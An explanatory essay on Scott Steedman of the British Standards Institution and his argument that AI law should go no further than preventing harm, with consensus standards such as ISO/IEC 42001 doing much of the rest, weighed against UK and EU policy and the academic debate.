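# Scott Steedman on consensus standards as a tool for AI regulation

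## Who Scott Steedman is and how a consensus standard is made

Scott Steedman is an engineer who directs standards work at the British Standards Institution (BSI), the body the UK recognises to run its standards committees and represent it abroad. A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as installing fire alarms or managing quality in a factory. Steedman has argued that the law on artificial intelligence should go no further than preventing harm, and that much of the rest can be left to standards, which organisations mostly follow by choice. How plausible this is depends largely on who writes standards and what a company has to do to meet one.

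His background is in construction. According to BSI, he started as a Fellow and Lecturer at the University of Cambridge and then worked for more than 20 years as a consultant in the built environment. TheBigRedGuide's *Scott Steedman*, a trade-press profile, lists earthquake engineering, forensic engineering and natural disasters among his specialisms. He joined BSI in January 2012 and its board that October. He was also a vice-president of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) from 2013 to 2017 and of its worldwide counterpart, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), from 2017 to 2021.

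Steedman is Director-General, Standards, at BSI. According to BSI (2025), the post covers its standards policy, its role as national standards body and the UK's membership of the international organisations. He sits on the boards of several of those organisations. BSI's *Our People* page still listed him in the post in late August 2026, and there has been no public sign of a successor.

He speaks on AI as an expert on standards, not as a computer scientist. In March 2022 he gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. The record of that hearing, Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022), lists him as a member of the AI Expert Group, which the government had set up to help deliver its national AI strategy. It also lists BSI as a sponsor of the parliamentary group.

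### BSI and the international bodies

BSI began in 1901 as the Engineering Standards Committee, received a Royal Charter in 1929 and took its present name in 1931, according to *British Standards Institution*, a profile from the Commonwealth business network CWEIC. A memorandum of understanding with the government recognises it as the national standards body, but it is not a government department, and it has no shareholders. At the end of 2025 it had 12,643 volunteer committee members on 1,564 committees. It published 2,813 standards that year, according to BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*.

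The BSI division that develops and sells standards, and does some advisory work, brought in £85.6 million of the organisation's £748.9 million revenue in 2025, a little over 11%. Audits, training and the certification of management systems brought in £313.9 million. Testing and certifying products, especially medical devices, brought in £287.4 million, and consulting £62 million. Certification here means an independent body's written confirmation that a product or organisation meets a standard. BSI uses the income from these services and from sales of standards to pay for its work as national standards body. Under this arrangement, BSI earns money when organisations take up standards that it helped to write.

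ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which handles electrical and electronic technology, each have one member per country. BSI is the UK's national member of both, and also of CEN, CENELEC (the European equivalent of the IEC) and ETSI (the European telecommunications body). A UK company that wants to change an ISO draft therefore goes through BSI. Companies can, however, directly join the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that also writes standards.

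The levels are linked by mirror committees, which are national committees that shadow international ones. The British mirror committee for AI is ART/1. Its members agree a UK view and take it to SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and to JTC 21, the European committee. Once ISO and IEC have finished a standard, BSI normally adopts it as a British Standard unless there is a specific national reason not to.

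### What counts as a consensus standard

People use the word "standard" for many kinds of norms, including professional ethics and a company's own quality targets. *Standards at a glance*, an introduction from the AI Standards Hub, defines it more narrowly as a document, produced by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives common and repeatable rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. The Hub is a UK project that the Alan Turing Institute leads with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. In ISO and IEC, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial point from any important group concerned. It does not require unanimity.

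A document qualifies as a consensus standard because of how people wrote and approved it, so a weak text would also qualify if nobody opposed it strongly enough.

At the 2022 hearing, Steedman said he was "not talking about standards as regulation" but about the agreed view of the people with a stake in the matter, which may then support regulation. Courts can enforce a law made by Parliament against people who never agreed to it, whereas a standard binds nobody until a law or contract requires it. The UK government's strategy for digital standards, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), treats this as an advantage, arguing that voluntary documents outside the statute book can adapt more easily as technology changes. Its description of standards as "not written into law" slightly oversimplifies, since regulations and treaties can formally recognise them.

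A regulator or government office that writes guidance may consult widely, but it decides the text alone. Government documents can also be called standards, as was the one on algorithmic transparency that the UK's Central Digital and Data Office published in 2021. A consensus standard can also draw on official texts. ETSI's committee drew on the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI for a European standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems.

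A company also writes its own code alone, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. Rolls-Royce published one in December 2020, the Aletheia Framework, a toolkit for showing that an AI system is trustworthy in safety-critical work. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce told the same 2022 hearing that her team had found only two such commercial frameworks when it started looking in 2019, and that there were now hundreds. She thought the growth was healthy but could cause confusion, and suggested that BSI might validate the frameworks so that smaller firms could tell which ones worked.

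Ethical principles are the most general of these texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a set for AI in 2019, and its 38 members, the European Union and nine other countries have signed up. Such principles set out aims like transparency or fairness but don't specify what a firm should do to achieve them, and an auditor would struggle to check whether the firm had met them.

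Lawyers call most of these instruments "soft law", meaning rules that shape conduct without being legally binding. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, uses the term broadly. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) lists standards with codes of conduct, guidelines, the findings of expert groups, open-source software and the requirements that buyers impose on suppliers. Standards belong there because the pressure to follow them usually comes from customers, investors and peers. But a buyer's requirement becomes binding once it is in a signed contract, as does a standard that the contract names. ICC wants governments to rely on standards more, but accepts that standards cannot extend a regulation or replace government.

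### How ISO/IEC 42001 came about

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. It is the most useful example here because it is the central AI standard that an organisation can certify against. Gavin Jones, who manages AI standards development at BSI, explained the process in an interview with Martin Cooper of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT.

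To start work on a standard, experts have to identify something that industry lacks and agree on a scope that is feasible and worth the effort. They then meet to write the text, which can take nine months or more because they proceed by consensus. An edited draft is posted online for two months so that anyone can comment on any part of it, and the committee discusses every comment. A two-month ballot follows, during which editorial comments are still allowed. After a final edit, each national body publishes the standard. BSI published the British edition, BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on 18 December 2023.

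Jones was describing the usual process, and for ISO/IEC 42001 he gave a date only for the final step. The stages he gave durations for add up to at least 13 months, not counting time to agree the scope or work through the comments. If comments at the ballot are editorial, anyone who wants to change the substance needs to act earlier, either in the drafting group or during the public comment period. At the 2022 hearing, Steedman urged his audience to comment on a draft standard on AI risk management, which had two days of public comment left, and promised that every comment would count.

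The committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 had 38 participating countries and 23 observing ones. Its working group, which wrote the text, included 17 experts from the UK and more than 80 from other countries. The British committee behind the UK experts, ART/1, had about 150 members. Jones named Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Qualcomm among their employers, along with the law firm DLA Piper, the British Computer Society, the government's technology department and the National Cyber Security Centre. He also counted more than 40 small and medium-sized firms. People still dispute who has the time and money to take part in standards committees.

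### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, meaning that it describes how an organisation should run itself. It has the same ten-clause layout as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a firm already certified to either will find much of it familiar.

ICAEW's *AI Governance* (2025), a set of slides from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, presents the standard's clauses as a cycle. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system covers, approves an AI policy, sets objectives and fixes the criteria for judging risks. Next it assigns roles, trains people and puts controls on its data, models and suppliers. It must keep a full inventory of where it uses AI and assess the legal, ethical, operational and financial risks of each use. It then monitors the results through internal audits and senior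 management reviews, and corrects any problems they reveal. The standard also gives guidance on assessing impacts, including those on society, and on how staff can report concerns.

Jones quoted a passage of the standard that lets organisations combine accepted frameworks, other international standards and their "own experience" when they design processes such as risk management. He said organisations select what is relevant to them, though a firm that wants a certificate must also follow the certification scheme's rules.

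The ICAEW slides give the example of a firm that uses AI to approve staff expenses. Suppose the firm has committed itself to being open with employees about the system. The table shows one way the firm might turn this principle of transparency into practical work. The details are invented, and another firm could reasonably choose others.

| Part of the management system | Task | Record that remains |
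|---|---|---|
| Policy | Promise staff that they will know when software has refused a claim, and why | Policy with a senior manager's approval |
| Inventory and roles | List the expenses tool and put the head of finance in charge of it | Inventory entry with a named owner |
| Risk and impact assessment | Work out who loses if the tool refuses claims without explanation | Assessment with a date and a decision |
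| Controls | Attach a reason to each refusal and offer an appeal to a person | Log of refusals, reasons and appeals |
| Audit and review | Check a sample of refusals for missing or useless reasons | Audit findings and minutes of the review |
| Correction | Fix the template that produced the useless reasons | Note of the change and a later re-check |

An outside auditor can check this. If a fifth of the entries in a log are missing reasons, the auditor has evidence that a control has failed, whereas "be transparent" gives an auditor nothing to inspect. The employee also gets a reason and someone to appeal to.

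But suppose that the tool wrongly refuses one claim in 20. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no minimum level of safety or accuracy for a model. The firm chooses its own risk criteria, so it could meet the standard if it has assessed the errors, judged them tolerable and kept the paperwork, even if a stricter competitor would have switched the tool off. According to the ICAEW slides, the standard concerns process and does not guarantee the quality of outputs, and a certificate reflects only how things stood at the time of the audit. The slides advise firms to combine the standard with technical controls, sound contracts and professional judgement.

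BSI sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001 separately from its assessments of how well AI systems perform. In 2025 it became the first body accredited by the UK Accreditation Service, which assesses certification bodies, to certify organisations against the standard. It delivered its first AI performance assessments the same year.

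## Steedman's argument for minimal regulation supported by standards

Steedman made his fullest statement on AI to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI on 14 March 2022. The group had asked five speakers to comment on the National AI Strategy, which the government had published in September 2021. He liked the strategy and spoke mostly about the kind of market he thought it should produce.

### From adoption to standards

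Steedman argued that Britain would see the benefits of AI only if organisations used it on a large scale, which would require the public to trust it. He therefore wanted "a market structure that delivers public trust through assurance", which he said other sectors already had but AI did not. Assurance means checking an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, and telling other people the result.

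He mostly didn't explain why assurance depends on standards. The UK government's press release *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, published two months earlier, explains that standards give organisations a common basis for verifying AI. If two auditors define bias differently, a buyer can't compare their reports. In the same release, which announced the AI Standards Hub, Steedman called international standards a vital tool for unlocking AI's economic potential, partly because they establish "a common language for all to use". The Hub would help people find standards and take part in writing them, through workshops, training and an online platform. Steedman told the parliamentary group in March that the Hub would not develop new standards.

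Steedman wanted "as minimum regulation as possible", aimed at preventing harm to the public or the environment "but allowing everything else". He did not count standards as regulation and placed them in "the middle" of this picture.

Someone could accept Steedman's case for standards without accepting his case for minimal law. They could agree that trust depends on assurance and conclude that Parliament should make assurance compulsory. Steedman's case for minimal law also depends on the premise that rules going beyond harm prevention do more harm to innovation than they do good, which he assumed in 2022 without arguing for it. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist at the same hearing, agreed with part of his approach. He wanted rules about what people use AI for, not about techniques such as neural networks, but he thought self-regulation was clearly failing in several areas.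 According to Big Innovation Centre's record of its recommendations, the group welcomed standards as a support for regulation but said that regulation was "definitely required". Ministers were closer to Steedman. Four months later DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, called for a "proportionate, light-touch" framework.

In January 2024, BSI announced ISO/IEC 42001 in *First-in-kind global guidance to support responsible AI management published* (2024), where Steedman said that UK organisations were using AI widely "despite the lack of an established regulatory framework". He presented the standard as help for companies "while governments consider how to regulate most effectively", and listed discrimination, safety blind spots and loss of privacy among the dangers. Standards, which in 2022 were meant to work alongside a small amount of law, were now also standing in for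 law that had not yet been written.

The same release reported a BSI poll of 10,000 adults in nine countries, in which 61% wanted international guidelines on AI and 38% used AI at work every day. Evidently many people will use AI without the guidelines they want. Certification has also been rare. Omkar Joshi, who runs BSI's global AI business, put the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates worldwide at only 500 or 600 in a Chinese interview, Yicai's *信任的锚点* ("anchor of trust", 2026). He still considered trust the biggest obstacle to adoption. That may be true of riskier uses, such as in hospitals, where doctors could refuse to work with a system, but it is hard to defend as a general rule.

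Assurance also has to be good to justify trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and found the quality of their services unclear. It agreed with Steedman that standards are the bedrock of quality assurance, but said that those for AI were still developing. Officials considered certifying assurance methods, such as bias audits, but decided the market was not ready, partly because certificates might imply a consensus that did not exist. They preferred to start by building an AI assurance profession. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (June 2026) reported that the group meant to help with this had begun work.

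BSI's own timetable had a similar gap. BSI launched certification against ISO/IEC 42001 two days after Steedman's statement (BSI, 2024). The international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems was not due until 31 July 2025, according to Quinn (2025). Firms could therefore buy certificates for about 18 months before the certifiers had an agreed standard to follow.

Steedman has said little about AI in public since. BSI (2024) announced that he would open its AI summit that October, but there is no published text of his remarks. He does not use the phrase "soft law" in any of these statements. Others apply it to AI standards, including the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) in *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*.

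### The graded scheme

Steedman wanted some uses of AI to be regulated more strictly than others. In other sectors, he said, some activities need prescriptive rules, some suit co-regulation or earned recognition, and some can be left to purely voluntary measures. Under co-regulation, the law sets the aim, and private bodies or standards supply part of the detail or the checking. Under earned recognition, a regulator inspects a firm less often because the firm has proved itself in another way, such as by holding a certificate.

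Steedman proposed that the people with a stake in AI first agree on the outcome they wanted and work out the minimum that the law must cover to protect consumers. They would then decide what could be achieved through "nudge and guidance" and what industry could do by itself.

Three examples show how this might go. Steedman did not discuss them, and the placements are illustrative.

Software that ranks patients in an emergency department belongs under prescriptive rules, because someone could die if it ranks a heart attack patient too low. The law might require tests on patients like the hospital's own, an independent check before first use, and a clinician who can overrule the ranking. Standards would supply the test methods.

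CV-screening software can exclude a group of applicants without anyone noticing. Britain's Equality Act 2010 already forbids discrimination in recruitment, which sets the goal for co-regulation. An employer could measure bias using ISO/IEC 24027, as BSI's own algorithm-testing service does, and have an outsider check the results. A regulator might then inspect certified employers less often.

A music app that recommends a dull song wastes three minutes of the listener's time. The market can deal with most problems of this kind, perhaps with some guidance on children's accounts.

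CV screening is the hardest of the three to place. A listener can change apps, but a rejected applicant is not the software company's customer and may never learn why they were rejected. The customers who could press for a voluntary standard are employers, and some of them may accept an unfair tool if it is fast.

The scheme also leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who decides when stakeholders disagree. Someone who counts an unexplained rejection as harm would want far more law than someone who counts only proven discrimination, yet both could call the law they want minimal.

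### Outcomes and the layer between law and market

Steedman said more about how to write the law in June 2025, at a hearing for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Financing and scaling UK science and technology* (2025). The hearing was about how technology companies grow, and AI came up only in passing, so his remarks there were about new technology in general.

Lord Borwick recalled that when he was designing an electric vehicle in 2004, the transport authority told him to crash it and then turn it over to find out how much electricity leaked out. Steedman took this as an example of prescriptive regulation. He preferred outcome-based regulation, which sets a result, such as doing something safely, and lets firms use standards to show that they have achieved it. This suits a fast-moving technology because legislators don't have to guess what the next design will look like.

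The drawback is that a firm may not know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. A standard can specify this, but then the people who wrote it have a large say in what the law means in practice. BSI's *Proportionate and adaptive governance* notes that following a linked guideline or standard sometimes counts as compliance with a regulation. A small firm in that position will probably follow the detailed text, whether Parliament or a committee wrote it. Regulators also need a way to observe the outcome. A meter can detect leaking current, but detecting bias in a screening tool may take thousands of job applications.

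Steedman called the national quality infrastructure "a kind of middleware between legislation, regulation and the market". Middleware is software that lets other programs work together. He counted seven functions in it: legislation and regulation, measurement, intellectual property, standards, testing and certification, accreditation, and market surveillance. For CV screening, a committee would agree how to measure bias and a private laboratory would measure it. An accreditation body would check that the laboratory was competent, and a regulator would pursue employers whose tools failed.

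Steedman cited medical devices as a field where this already happens. Private "approved bodies" check high-risk products before sale, acting as what he called "a kind of coregulator". These checks are compulsory, so his preference for minimal law leaves room for strict law where the danger is serious. BSI sells such checks and stands to gain if governments use the model for AI.

### The nanotechnology precedent

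In 2022 Steedman cited nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, as a precedent for AI. He said, without giving details, that standards in that field had helped to turn science into industry "very effectively without regulation or minimum".

Some of the early standards dealt with vocabulary. In 2005 BSI published PAS 71, a glossary for nanoparticles. A PAS (Publicly Available Specification) is a standard that BSI produces by a shortened process. Shared terms help an industry because a buyer and a supplier who disagree about what a nanoparticle is will struggle to write a contract. This fits Steedman's point about a common language.

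But the companies were always subject to law. Britain's 2002 regulations on hazardous substances protected workers who handled the materials, and the EU's chemicals law, REACH, applied to the substances themselves. More specific rules followed, with cosmetics companies having to label nanomaterials in their ingredients since 2013 and the EU adding requirements for nanomaterials to REACH from 2020. The precedent therefore supports using standards on top of a good deal of general law while legislators work out what other rules are needed. It is little evidence of how an industry would fare with standards alone.

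It also doesn't establish that standards caused the success. Steedman told the Lords in 2025 that it was hard to separate cause and effect between standards and investors' trust in new technology. He gave examples, including a company from Imperial College that made compostable plastics. The company needed a test method, and within a few years of getting one it had become a global business.

A summary report on BSI's website describes a staged approach similar to what happened with nanotechnology. Companies and scientists first help to write PASs or consensus standards, which become guidelines as experience grows. Binding law about outcomes then follows, through "a more openly democratic process", and the earlier standards help legislators to write it.

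### Whether standards can keep pace

At the 2025 hearing Baroness Young, a former regulator and an admirer of standards, asked whether starting on them too early might push people towards common views and away from odd but useful ideas. Steedman replied that timing matters. Early on, he said, people mostly want to agree on terms, and they can revise the document as they learn. In plastic electronics, he said, companies had waited too long and then struggled to build a supply chain because they couldn't agree what they were buying. He accepted that a community might hamper itself with its own standards but thought it "a bit unlikely", since its members can change a standard "the day it does not work for them".

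This answer is good for the people who wrote the standard but weaker for someone who enters the market two years later with a different design and finds that buyers already expect the old one. The original members may have little reason to revise a standard that suits their products. Steedman himself told the committee that the telecoms industry had created trouble when governments left it to set standards alone.

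Revision also takes time, though BSI has ways to shorten it. A PAS takes a matter of months and has a shelf life of two years. BSI Flex borrows the "sprint" from software development. A group drafts a standard, tries it for four weeks, then meets again to change whatever didn't work.

International standards are slower. The main stages that Gavin Jones of BSI described add up to at least 13 months, although Standards Norway's training booklet *Opplæringstrinn II* gives a range of 9 to 36 months. ISO's project planner has tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months.

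AI models change a lot in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on METR's largely software tasks this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly twelvefold in thirteen months. The table applies the same calculation to other periods. The longer ones are less certain, because the rate may not hold.

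| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| One Flex cycle | 4 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Shortest ISO route | 9 months | 6 times |
| Main stages that Jones described | 13 months | 12 times |
| Shelf life of a PAS | 2 years | 100 times |
| Longest ISO track | 3 years | 1,000 times |

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model with 12 times the horizon is therefore not 12 times as capable. The doubling time looks fairly solid. It changed by less than 10% each time ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 10 to 16 over 13 months.

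How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. METR's test shows how quickly a technical measure can become outdated. METR released the original tasks in March 2025. By January 2026, when it published *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had revised the set and was still adding long tasks so that models wouldn't outgrow it. By that March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, was calling the test "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She put the best model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A committee that started turning the original test into a standard on the day of its release, and took 13 months, would have published it in April 2026.

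Replacing such a test is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

ISO/IEC 42001 should last longer because it is a management standard. However good the models become, a company will still need to know where it uses AI, who is responsible and what has gone wrong. But a company that reviews its risks once a year can still fall behind, because the time horizon of the best models will have grown about tenfold between reviews. The standard also lasts partly because it leaves each company to decide how safe its systems must be.

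Committees can write technical tests faster if they consult fewer people. ISO gives its national members three months to vote and comment on a draft, and they are supposed to show it to as many kinds of people at home as possible. The draft passes if two-thirds of the countries participating in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Four weeks leaves little time for this consultation and voting. Steedman described Flex as producing standards "for piloting by small groups", and said that on security matters a client or the government might give more direction, with less than "full stakeholder engagement". He was also attracted to consortium-style standards, which have looser governance than the formal system.

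A standards process can be both fast and broad. Steedman told the Lords that BSI had led a workshop process on net-zero principles that involved more than 1,200 people from 100 countries and took six months. But principles are easier to agree on than test methods, and work to turn the net-zero principles into a full international standard was still under way when he spoke.

Losing consultation would be serious for AI, because Steedman's case for standards rests on the agreement of the people affected. A document written by a few companies in a month has much less claim to that agreement and starts to resemble a company code. Frequent revision gives consumer groups and small firms another chance to take part, but by then large buyers may have written the first version into their contracts.

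## Whether voluntary standards work without legal force

A standard achieves little if the firms that cause the most trouble ignore it. Steedman's answer is to set a legal minimum and use standards alongside it. In its strongest form, this position doesn't depend on every firm adopting a standard, because the law would already deal with serious harm. Standards would only have to work where the stakes are lower, or where customers can tell a good product from a bad one.

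Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, go further in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). They argue that private standards should be the main way of governing AI, with government as a backstop. Opponents of both positions think too few firms will follow standards unless the law requires the result the standards are meant to achieve.

### The "second-best" case for private standards

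Mueller and Yoo think an ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but that no institution can be all of these at once. Democratic safeguards take time, for instance, and the people who know most about AI often have a financial interest in it. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, and conclude that standards are the most promising "second-best" option. The table summarises their comparison.

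| Dimension | Advantage of standards | Weakness that Mueller and Yoo concede |
|---|---|---|
| Governance architecture | Rival standards compete, and firms pick what works | Firms may ignore a costly standard or prefer a lax one |
| Participation | Committees draw on experts whom governments struggle to hire | Large firms have more staff and knowledge, and may steer the text |
| Agility | Committees can revise a text without new legislation | Haste can produce untested standards or shut people out |
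| Scale | Firms in many countries can use the same document | Governments may try to steer committees for national advantage |

The evidence that standards are more agile than law is mixed. EU officials spent more than a year on a draft AI law that assumed each system would have a specific use, and lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT came out. But ISO also planned badly when it designed a network architecture in advance. Many governments backed the architecture, yet by the early 1990s it was losing to internet protocols that engineers had tried out first.

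The weakest part of Mueller and Yoo's argument is the claim that firms will choose good standards. One of their examples is Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range. Few people want a laptop without Wi-Fi, so this kind of standard hardly needs enforcing. But with a standard for reducing bias, the firm pays for the testing and other people get most of the benefit. Mueller and Yoo accept that such a standard might not help a company's profits, at least in the short term.

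They give three reasons why firms might adopt it anyway: firms may fear that regulation will follow if they don't, they are already liable under discrimination and negligence law, and the public may turn against a company that picks a lax standard over a stricter one. The first two reasons depend on the law. The third depends on people noticing, and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know which standard, if any, the screening software met. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government blog post, notes that scandals helped to bring about change in the sustainability sector. This suggests that public pressure can work, but sometimes only after harm has been done.

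Mueller and Yoo also mostly leave out the most relevant option here, standards backed by law. For reasons of space, they compare standards mainly with traditional regulation, and never properly compare that option with standards alone. Their best arguments, about expertise and speed, support letting committees write the technical detail, but Parliament could accept all of them and still require firms to achieve the result.

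### The case for legal duties

People who hold the opposite view often start from Michael Wooldridge's remark at the 2022 hearing that self-regulation was failing in some areas. But he didn't name the areas, and he was sceptical of the EU's plan for a general AI law. The parliamentary group's recommendations, as recorded by Big Innovation Centre, include the much more sweeping claim that "self-regulation does not work with AI".

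Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, support the British practice of leaving AI to existing regulators, because the risks of a medical system differ from those of a warehouse system. But they call industry self-regulation "demonstrably flawed" and want the government to put its principles for AI into statute, which would oblige regulators to treat AI as a priority. They also reject the idea that weaker rules produce more innovation. They argue that scandals would reduce trust in AI, and that firms unsure what the law allowed would hold back. This challenges the premise Steedman assumed in 2022.

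They argue against self-regulation by pointing out that large technology companies have fired ethics teams whose work clashed with the companies' business interests. This is a good reason to distrust a company's internal promises, but it is weaker evidence against consensus standards, because outsiders help to write them and outside auditors can check compliance. A company can still drop a certificate, as it can disband a team, but its customers are more likely to notice.

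Roberts and colleagues also worry about general-purpose AI that many sectors use, such as the models behind chatbots. Regulators might interpret the same principle differently, and companies might look for the most lenient regulator. A standard that several regulators recognise could reduce that problem, and the British government proposed roughly this.

### How a regulator can give a standard force

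The British approach comes from DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. It set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- people should be told enough about when and how a system is making decisions
- systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
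- it should be clear who is responsible for a system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right ("contestability and redress").

Under this principles-based approach, the government states broad principles and regulators apply them in their own sectors. Ministers proposed no general AI statute and no new AI regulator. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary.

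Standards were supposed to supply the practical detail. DSIT suggested that regulators first encourage general standards, such as those on risk management, then standards on particular problems such as bias, and finally standards for individual sectors. DSIT's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) named 17 standards for regulators to consider, including ISO/IEC 42001, although six were unfinished. Regulators could cite these in their own guidance, but DSIT did not ask them to prescribe any.

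A standard on such a list is still voluntary, but it can come to matter a great deal. For example, the white paper suggests that the equality regulator could promote bias standards for employers' use of CV-screening software.

1. The Equality Act forbids the employer to discriminate. At this stage, that is the only binding rule.
2. The regulator publishes guidance that names a bias standard as one way to find and reduce the problem. The employer can still use another method.
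3. A rejected applicant brings a claim. The employer produces its test records as evidence, while an employer that ignored the guidance has to explain what it did instead. Good records don't settle the case, because carefully tested software can still discriminate.
4. Large buyers, including government departments, decide that the standard lowers their risk and write it into their contracts. A supplier must now follow it or lose the sale.

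By the fourth step a small supplier has little choice, even though Parliament has passed no new law. Something like this may have begun. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by techUK, the trade association for British technology firms, describes investors who require evidence of assurance, insurers who consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams who are starting to put AI governance into contracts. It is hard to tell how common these practices are.

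Sanchez-Graells, in *Initial guidance on pro-innovation AI regulation*, objects that this route gives standards bodies too much power. He expects regulators with little AI expertise to treat the listed standards as their default, which would amount to industry self-regulation behind an appearance of public oversight. He wants DSIT to check the standards against the principles itself instead of leaving each regulator to do so. He notes that none of the standards covers contestability and redress, the principle that would let a rejected applicant challenge the decision.

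### Standards under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets compulsory requirements for companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as CV-screening software, including requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards, which are European standards that support an EU law and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

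Harmonised standards are voluntary too. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough. The main difference from Britain is that the company must meet the Act's requirements whichever method it uses. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a company the presumption of conformity, and the European committees have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act.

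Work on the standards for the EU's AI Act has been slow. When *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation* (Rhode, 2024) described the system, none of the standards yet had a formal link to the legislation. The Act as passed would have applied most of the high-risk duties from August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still not ready, the Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A law that relies on standards committees for its detail can therefore be delayed when their work is late. Britain has avoided this problem mainly because it has no comparable duties.

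### British policy since 2025

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which followed Sunak's, concentrated on building a market for assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap, it said the market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Besides the consortium to develop the profession, ministers promised a skills framework and an innovation fund, but none of these requires a company to buy assurance.

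Officials also considered having the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredit assurance firms. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the main drawback was that the standards needed for this were too few and too narrow. This is a problem for Steedman's argument that standards make assurance possible and assurance makes people trust AI.

In its June 2026 strategy for digital standards, the UK government called them "a more flexible alternative to regulation". This went a little further than Steedman, who has usually described standards as working alongside a small amount of law. The government promised to report its progress every year and said its approach was unlikely to change significantly.

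The government changed within weeks. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that by late July Andy Burnham was prime minister and DSIT, which had led on digital standards, no longer existed. The new government has promoted AI too. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury announced a package to spread AI's benefits, help British AI firms grow and protect the country from threats. But ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

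Burnham has talked about much larger dangers than biased software. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported his warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

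A management standard that lets each company set its own risk limits is a poor tool for controlling the risks of the most powerful AI systems. Steedman's principle could still allow strict laws on these systems, since he wants regulation to prevent harm to the public. The legal minimum would then be much larger than the word "minimum" suggests.

### The building-data precedent

Steedman uses building data as an example of how an industry comes to agree on a standard. The government told the construction industry to agree a standard or have one imposed on it. The result was PAS 1192, a series of specifications for how architects, engineers and contractors manage and exchange digital information about a building. It later became the basis for an international standard, ISO 19650.

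This is better evidence that the threat of compulsion works than that voluntary standards do. The industry wrote the text, which fits Steedman's view that the people affected should agree the details. But the government made it act, and was also a very large customer. From 2016 the government required digital building models on projects that central departments procured, so firms that wanted this work had to adopt the new methods.

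Construction firms also had their own reasons to cooperate. A contractor who can't use the architect's files loses time and money, much as a laptop maker would lose sales without Wi-Fi. Bias in CV screening is a harder case because most employers don't sell to the government and may never notice the good applicants their software rejected.

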